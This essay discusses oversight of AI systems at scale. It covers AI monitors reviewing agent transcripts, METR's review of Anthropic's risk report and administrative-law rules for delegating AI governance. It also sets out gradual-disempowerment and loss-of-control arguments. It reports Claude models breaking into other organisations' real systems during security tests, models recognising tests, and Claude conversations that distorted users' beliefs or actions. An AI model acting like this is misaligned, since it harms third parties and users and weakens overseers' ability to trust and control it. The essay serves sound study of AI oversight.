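Reading one week's 100,000 flagged transcripts at ten minutes each would take more than 400 people working full time. Reading 50 million in a week would take over 200,000. A company whose AI produces this much must reduce the output, leave most of it unread or have AI read it. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) similarly argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that manual oversight may fail at the scale on which AI operates, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its shortcomings.

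Safety research faces the same pressure. If AI doubles the pace at which a company improves its models' capabilities and safety researchers don't use it, safety research falls further behind with each model. AI is also getting better at the judgement that research requires. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

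An AI checker can also catch problems that people miss. TokenFeed reports Anthropic's finding that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the problems that human reviewers missed. If people catch 80 out of 100 bugs, adding Claude would raise the total to about 87. That is a good reason to use Claude alongside human reviewers but not to replace them, because the finding doesn't show how many of the original 80 Claude would have caught alone.

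AI can check large amounts of material but can also miss some of it, as a search by Anthropic in the summer of 2026 shows. Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to be simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. To find such cases quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent, scanned about 141,000 transcripts and identified three incidents. The agent had missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered these in August, while assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in them.

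Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. Claude found the same four incidents and no others as serious. One person spending ten minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 750 working years, so AI made the search possible. But the first search's mistake came to light only because people were preparing for an outside check, and confidence in the second search depends largely on Claude.

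### Whether people can judge the checker

The more a company relies on an AI checker, the harder it becomes for people to tell whether the checker works well. Each week, Anthropic's staff receive the 50 transcripts that an automated system ranks highest. Reading them shows whether the alarms were justified, but not what is in the transcripts the system ranked lower. People who stop reading ordinary transcripts also lose their sense of what the agents normally do. Any loss of programming skill would make it harder to end the reliance on AI auditors that Bernardi and colleagues describe.

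A checker may also share the faults of whatever it checks. Suppose Claude makes 100 serious mistakes in a month's code. An independent reviewer that catches 90% of them leaves 10. But if the reviewer is also Claude, it might miss half the mistakes for the same reasons it made them. If it catches 90% of the other half, 55 mistakes remain. The company's records would list 45 corrected mistakes, the same number as if Claude had made only 50 and the reviewer had caught 90% of them.

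Claude has also commented on the case for its own safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which assesses the dangers from the company's models, includes a section headed "Claude's review of this risk assessment". An extra critical review does no harm as long as people give Claude's approval little weight. The report also covers evaluations of the company's automated monitoring, and in it Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

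In a passage quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic warns that if AI systems came to build their successors entirely on their own, rare cases of models pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment) could become more frequent but "less understood until we lose control of them". Kolt and colleagues warn that using AI models to evaluate other models' safety could set off dangerous feedback loops. Both warnings are predictions, and neither includes an estimate of likelihood.

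AI monitoring is clearly better than leaving millions of transcripts unread. It is harder to say whether it is also better than running fewer agents, which competition discourages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to develop its AI. On that reading, the company delegates research largely to keep up. Monitoring the agents is adaptation in the strict sense, but each agent Anthropic runs adds to the hazard.

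### METR's review and the limits of interpretability

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August safety case, which argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

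METR's review was fairly brief and used only the internal version of Anthropic's report, so METR had not inspected the monitoring itself. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

A safety case that depends on limited capability gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic is using its models to speed up that improvement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. By then, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic was describing itself as close to the threshold for drastically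 faster progress. If METR is right about July, the warning came late, even though the company had been tracking the trend closely.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, might eventually let people check a model without relying on its own account or another model's. Jack Lindsey announced in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026 that the team was shifting its focus from explaining models completely to safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months. Complete explanation had proved difficult, but translating a model's internal activity into text was going better. Tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, though the team did not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An alarm from such a tool is therefore worth investigating, but there is little reason to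 remove other safeguards because the tool has not raised an alarm.

### Rules from administrative law

Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, proposes that people who delegate the governance of AI to AI borrow the rules that American law uses to control government agencies. Legislatures have long delegated decisions to agencies, such as medicines regulators, that have more expertise than the politicians who created them and the judges who review their decisions. These agencies may also drift from their purpose, perhaps because the industries they regulate gain too much influence over them.

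Some of these rules limit what Congress can delegate. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit when it delegates a major question. Caputo suggests giving an AI similarly limited tasks with clear guidance. People would make, or at least closely supervise, certain decisions, such as which levels of risk a company treats as critical.

Judges often can't tell whether an agency's technical decision was correct, but they can check whether it considered all the evidence and gave its real reasons rather than plausible ones invented afterwards. Agencies must also announce proposed rules and consider comments from the public, who may know things the experts don't. Caputo proposes that people require the same of an AI that makes decisions about governance.

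Caputo thinks it is often sensible to rely on someone more competent, and that AI may sometimes be more competent than people. For example, an AI could determine when a new model needs a full safety evaluation, though an accountable person might still have to approve the result. An AI could also decide where to send red-teamers, the people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, if it explained its choices and a person approved any very large shift.

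Caputo presents this as a preliminary sketch and acknowledges that American administrative law is in upheaval. In 2024, for instance, the Supreme Court ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of the laws that give them their powers.

### Choosing which transcripts people read

Suppose Anthropic used Caputo's rules to decide whether an AI may choose the 50 transcripts that people read each week. The case for delegating is strong, because sorting 100,000 transcripts by hand would take hundreds of people. Staff would write the criteria to supply an intelligible principle. For example, staff might rank first any transcript in which an agent tried to get around a restriction or hide what it had done. The AI could propose changes to the criteria but not adopt them. A named person would decide how many transcripts people read and what to do about an agent that misbehaves.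 Staff and outside evaluators could comment on the criteria, which is probably as close to public consultation as a company can get with confidential material.

Judicial review is harder to reproduce. Courts usually learn of an agency's mistake when someone harmed by it brings a case, but nobody will complain about a transcript that the AI wrongly ranked low. The AI could record a reason for each of the 99,950 low rankings, but people wouldn't have time to read those either. Courts are also separate from the agencies they review. Caputo does not discuss whether a second AI could take the court's place, and another copy of Claude would be a poor choice if it had the same blind spots.

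The reasons an AI gives might also not be its real ones. Caputo hopes that interpretability and similar techniques will reveal more about an AI's reasons than a court can learn about an official's. Going by Lindsey's account, the tools can't yet be relied on to do that.

It would help if staff also read 50 transcripts a week chosen at random from those ranked low. If one in a thousand of these contains a serious problem, staff would have a 93% chance of finding at least one within a year. If it is one in 100,000, the chance is less than 3%, and they would miss about 50 serious cases in that time. With written criteria and a random sample, Anthropic could reasonably delegate the sorting if it mainly feared common errors. For rare and catastrophic errors, it would need some protection that doesn't depend on the ranking.

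### A 14-day wait and a six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced measures to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making models more capable. If a new model speeds up research by 20% compared with its predecessor, waiting two weeks loses only about three days of progress. Since the rule covers only capabilities research, it could give safety researchers a head start with the new model.

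A two-week wait may be long enough to notice an obvious fault, but not a rare one. Over those two weeks, staff who read 50 random transcripts a week would have about a one in ten chance of finding a problem that occurs in one transcript in a thousand. They would have to read far more for the wait to be a serious test.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a seventeenth of the six weeks. One would expect a small effect if rivals keep training and Anthropic's own research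 continues. The estimate covers only the postponement, so the delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic's security and alignment are much better by January.

A longer slowdown would probably require an agreement. Mowshowitz had concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators on its own but would take other pacing measures only if the whole industry did. The November delay is a modest exception. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Anthropic expects that such coordination would change its own figures, including the share of research that Claude leads. If rivals had to slow down too, a company could run fewer agents and read more of what they did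 without falling behind.

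## The argument that many delegations could end human control

Anthropic delegates research to AI partly to keep up with its rivals. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect almost every firm, government and household to face the same pressure. They argue that many separate decisions to replace people with AI could add up to a permanent loss of human influence. In their scenario nobody seizes power, whereas most scenarios of AI catastrophe involve a sudden takeover by a system that escapes control. Each AI system may do roughly what its owner asked, and each decision to use one may be sensible on its own.

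The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though imperfectly, and nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence these institutions partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions need their work, taxes, attention and consent.
3. AI could come to do nearly everything that institutions need people for, and do it better or more cheaply.
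4. Competition rewards the firms and governments that replace people sooner, and those that hold back lose ground.
5. As institutions need people less, both kinds of influence weaken, and institutions drift away from what people want.
6. Losses in the economy, culture and the state make one another worse.
7. People could therefore end up permanently unable to command resources or affect what happens to them.

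The argument depends heavily on its second premise. Pay for work has made up about 60% of America's national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people, who can pay because they work too. Governments also need people as taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, which gives them a reason to educate their citizens and avoid provoking them. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. A belief that ruined everyone who held it used to die out with its believers, but AI systems could keep such a belief in circulation.

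The third premise is a prediction. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to more complex work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI may take over the complex work as well. If AI leaves a large share of that work to people, institutions will still need them and the argument loses most of its force.

Competition could have effects before AI is good enough to replace anyone. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, and employers will then need AI because they can't find people. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) predicts that governments, too, will treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck and remove it. But governments keep some slow procedures on purpose, and many countries still use juries even though a jury costs more than a single judge.

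In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer while AI makes a growing share of the decisions, so the usual economic statistics would give little warning. In the more extreme one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in human extinction.

### A state that no longer needs its workers

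A hypothetical country with ten million adults shows how a government could lose its reasons to listen to its citizens. At first, the government raises $100 billion a year, mostly from taxes on wages. Later, AI companies earn most of the country's income, and the government raises $300 billion a year, mostly from taxes on those companies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | $80 billion | $30 billion |
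| Tax from AI companies | $20 billion | $270 billion |
| Revenue lost if strikes cut wages by a tenth | 8% | 1% |
| Revenue lost if AI companies move a tenth of their business abroad | 2% | 9% |

A strike that would once have forced the government to negotiate now costs it 1% of its revenue, while a threat from the AI companies to leave has become serious. The government can easily afford to pay every adult $15,000 a year with half its revenue, and most people might be better off than before. But they would depend on these payments much more than the government depended on their taxes.

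Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden. Redistribution makes up for the economic loss, but it also makes people rely more on the state just as the state has less reason to serve them. A government that regulated AI-made propaganda to protect its citizens would likewise gain more control over what they read. If people owned shares in the AI companies, they wouldn't have to rely on the annual budget, but they would still need the state to enforce their ownership. People who lived on dividends alone would have no wages to fall back on if they lost their shares.

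The best real-world evidence comes from states funded by oil, which Kulveit and colleagues cite as examples of governments that depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Norway is an exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that institutions can survive a change in who funds them. Pensioners also fit the argument poorly, because they do little paid work, yet politicians court them for their votes.

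But votes count only because officials, judges and soldiers respect the result. Norway's government still needs Norwegians to fill those jobs. If AI filled them, the government would depend on its citizens less than any oil state does today, so the historical record isn't enough to determine what would happen.

### From dependence to disempowerment

People already depend heavily on systems that they control. A long blackout in a heat wave would kill many people in Phoenix, but Phoenix still governs its power supply. Engineers can tell whether the grid works, regulators can change the terms on which companies run it, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint the regulators. An argument that dependence leads to disempowerment therefore needs further premises.

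The argument first assumes that people cannot judge what the systems do. A power failure is obvious, but a flaw in an AI-drafted tax code might not be, especially if only another AI could follow how it was drafted. AI companies already have trouble judging the AI that checks their models.

For many delegations to end human control, people must also be unable to refuse the AI systems or replace them, either with a rival's product or with people who still know the work. Employers flooded with AI-written applications are close to being unable to refuse.

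Finally, the aims of the systems or their owners must differ from the public's. Even an obedient AI may help a ministry enlarge its budget and avoid scrutiny. If a few owners direct the systems for their own benefit, most people lose control but humanity as a whole doesn't, so the danger is better described as a concentration of power. Strictly speaking, people who can't judge, replace or refuse a system have lost control of it even if it treats them well, but the difference in aims determines whether they come to harm.

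The loss must also last. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and can't realistically regain it, so delegation or a temporary loss of control is not enough. They also insist that evidence for one step, such as growing reliance on AI, doesn't establish the next.

Small disagreements about each premise produce large disagreements about the conclusion, because all the premises must hold. Suppose there are five: people can't judge the AI systems, can't replace them and can't refuse them, the systems' aims differ from people's, and the loss of control is permanent. If each has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, the chance that all five hold is 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 3%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

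The British monarchy is one example of a ruler keeping an office after losing its power. Britain's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King doesn't decide how much it collects or how the government spends the money. However, much of that change followed open conflict. Parliament's side executed one king in 1649, and another fled in 1688. The monarchy therefore shows that formal authority can remain after real control is gone, but it is weaker evidence that this can happen without anybody noticing.

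### A state of vulnerability

Dependence could also create the conditions for a sudden disaster. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves out gradual disempowerment and describes a "state of vulnerability". Society is in this state when a capable AI system has, or could obtain without further human help, enough resources, tools and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction.

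People can create the conditions for losing control by delegating too much to AI, even if the AI does no scheming. A defence ministry might give an AI system wide permissions over its networks because a rival had done so, or because officials had misjudged the risk. The ministry would then depend on the system much as a suburb depends on the levee that protects it.

Stix and colleagues think that most paths from this state eventually lead to a loss of control, because nobody can guarantee that a malfunction will never happen. If the chance of a sufficiently bad one is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

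1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1%, the chance over a century is 63%, and with *p* at 0.1% it is about 10%. So even a small yearly risk adds up if it stays constant. If it started at 1% and halved every year as safeguards improved, the total would never exceed 2%. The conclusion that disaster is likely therefore assumes that safety doesn't improve fast enough. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the risk.

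Most malfunctions would also be too minor to matter. Their own example is a rare string of letters that made early GPT models answer as if the user had asked about a different word. Still, their main advice doesn't depend on how often serious malfunctions occur. They recommend giving each system only the tools and permissions its task requires, which is much easier before an organisation has built its work around broader access.

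### Conversations with Claude

Direct evidence of disempowerment is scarce, and the largest study concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief that the neighbours were spying on them, call a partner "toxic", or write every message in a courtship. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the person did next.

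Severe cases were rare. About 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. The rates for moral judgements and for actions were lower, though each was above 1 in 10,000. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on health, and less than 1% of those on software, the most common subject.

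In some conversations, the users' own words suggested that the harm had happened. About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and most of these users went on believing it. In about 1 in 5,600, a user had acted against their own values, typically by sending a message that Claude had drafted, and some then wrote things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, since many people who regret a message won't come back to tell the chatbot. At 100 million conversations a day, even the low rate of severe reality distortion would mean about 76,000 cases daily.

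Sharma and colleagues studied changes over time using more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, especially from around June 2025. A shift towards riskier subjects doesn't explain all of the rise, because the share also rose within those subjects. But people may have become more willing to confide in Claude. They may also have submitted fewer complaints about basic mistakes as Claude made fewer of them, which would have made personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

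Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, which is worrying for a company that trains its models on approval. Ratings were lower, however, where users had acted on Claude's words and regretted it. In a separate test on 360 artificial prompts, one of Anthropic's models for predicting which answers people prefer neither favoured nor penalised disempowering answers overall.

The study also covers only one company's product and treats each conversation in isolation, so it can't track a person who grows more reliant over months. Claude models also did the grading. More than 95% of their ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rating of "moderate" where the human chose "severe" counts as close agreement. Sharma and colleagues accept that their figures are imprecise.

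Their definitions are useful beyond the study because they distinguish losing a skill from losing control. A sailor who uses GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars has lost a skill but can still see where the ship is and choose where to go. Someone who asks Claude whether to leave a marriage, and obeys, has given up control of the decision, perhaps without losing any skill. Neither example shows whether employers or governments need people less, and Sharma and colleagues say the process described in *Gradual Disempowerment* is more permanent and structural than anything they measured.

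### Attempts to measure human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose several society-wide indicators. Economists could track the share of national income that goes to AI, separately from the shares that go to labour and capital, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Others could track what proportion of popular books and films people still create, how complicated laws have become, and how much AI contributes to drafting them.

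Most of these measures would track replacement, which can happen without a loss of control. Labour's share of income would fall even in a country where everyone lived well on dividends and governed themselves as before, and laws can become unreadable without AI. A more direct measure, also on the list, is whether democratic procedures still change outcomes. Researchers could check, for instance, how often a clear shift in public opinion changes policy, and whether this happens less often in the areas of government that use the most AI.

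For a single person who takes advice from an AI, *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) offers a formula. In simplified notation, it is

D = V(alone) − E[V(with AI)]

V(alone) is how well the person could have done with no adviser, and E[V(with AI)] is how well they can expect to do given how they actually respond to the advice. Both measure success by the person's original goals. Suppose a person would score 60 alone on an invented scale. If good advice raises their expected score to 75, D is −15, which is a gain. If they come to follow bad advice and can expect only 45, D is 15, which is a loss.

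The paper also models what people can still achieve if they ignore the adviser, which declines as the adviser's influence over them grows. Good advice can therefore improve someone's results while reducing what they could achieve without it, leaving them dependent but not disempowered. The formula doesn't cover an adviser that changes what the person wants, as may have happened to some of the users in Sharma and colleagues' study.

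*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and proposes that AI systems try to increase it across the population. The paper acknowledges that such a system might sometimes manipulate people's beliefs or refuse a request to pause. The paper also leaves out people's ability to influence one another, which makes up most of politics.

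*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework. It warns that small reductions in human control might go unnoticed until commanders had already given up their authority. For now, there is no agreed way to check whether disempowerment is under way.

### Slow change and organised resistance

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that people will stay in control. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. A new capability has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange whole buildings around them. Change is slowest where mistakes are dangerous,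 since regulators and customers demand evidence first.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without making it perfectly trustworthy. Companies can audit a system, restrict its permissions and build in ways to shut it down, and they have good commercial reasons to do so, because a system that nobody can control isn't much use. They expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of directing and overseeing AI.

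Some organisations, such as Anthropic, have already adopted AI much faster than factories adopted electricity. Hospitals and courts move more slowly, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. Slow adoption gives people time to respond, but it doesn't refute an argument about gradual change, because they may not use that time. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also push firms to cut oversight jobs, since these cost money and AI, unlike electric motors, can be given supervisory work.

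Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in accounts of gradual disempowerment, every feedback makes matters worse and people look on without organising to stop it. But English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. The professionals whom AI now threatens may be better at organising than weavers were. Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI so differently. People may react to what they expect AI to do, so a social upheaval, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity", could come before the technology is ready.

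The objection makes a quiet and uniform slide less believable, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed their scripts. If AI removed that need, a strike would do the studios little harm, just as it does the government little harm in the tax example. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could help a state stop protests before they grow. Organised resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while employers and governments still need the people who resist.

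### AI that represents people

Some critics think handing over decisions could be good for people. The online post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and that an AI truly aligned with them could handle hard problems better. People might then have more effective control over their situation, and refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. For example, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer might get far more out of a dispute by letting a competent AI negotiate. The post also includes a guess that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

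Kulveit and colleagues partly agree. Their own remedies include AI delegates that argue for people's interests and can keep up with the systems that replace people. But they deny that aligning each AI with its designer's intentions is enough, because the important question is whose intentions count. If a government's AI serves the government as an institution, citizens gain nothing from that alignment. If it serves the president personally, it could help the president become a dictator. Personal delegates would avoid both problems, but rich people might get better delegates.

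The users in Sharma and colleagues' study approved of many conversations that could have distorted their judgement, so people may not choose the delegate that serves them best. A company that trained delegates to win approval might produce flatterers. The case for delegates is therefore strongest where people can check the results and dismiss a delegate, as they can with a lawyer. The tenant can see whether the deposit came back, but a voter would find it much harder to judge a delegate that had spent ten years bargaining over pension law with other people's delegates.

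### The cost of refusing AI

Refusing AI can also reduce people's power. A country without AI defences would be easier for hackers to rob, and an army without AI might lose to one that used it. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One lets AI replace people freely and grows by 6% a year, while the other protects human jobs and grows by 3%. After 24 years the first economy is about twice the size of the second, and the first country can probably buy more weapons and more influence abroad. The cautious country may then have to accept rules that the other one makes.

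Kulveit and colleagues themselves warn that if only some countries hold back, the strongest economies may be those where people have the least power. They quote MacInnes and colleagues, who concluded from a study of competition between states that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people." The objection is therefore right that refusing alone can be self-defeating, but it also supports the fourth premise of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. If nobody can hold back without falling behind, the pressure to replace people is as strong as they fear. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that limits on AI will need international coordination, and that even then limits will mostly gain time.

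But a country could take a middle course, automating factories and network defence while keeping people as judges, legislators and senior officials. If that slowed growth by a tenth of a percentage point each year, the economy after 24 years would be about 2% smaller than if it had automated those jobs too. Many voters might accept that loss. The loss would grow if AI became much better than people at governing, and so would the temptation to automate the government jobs as well.
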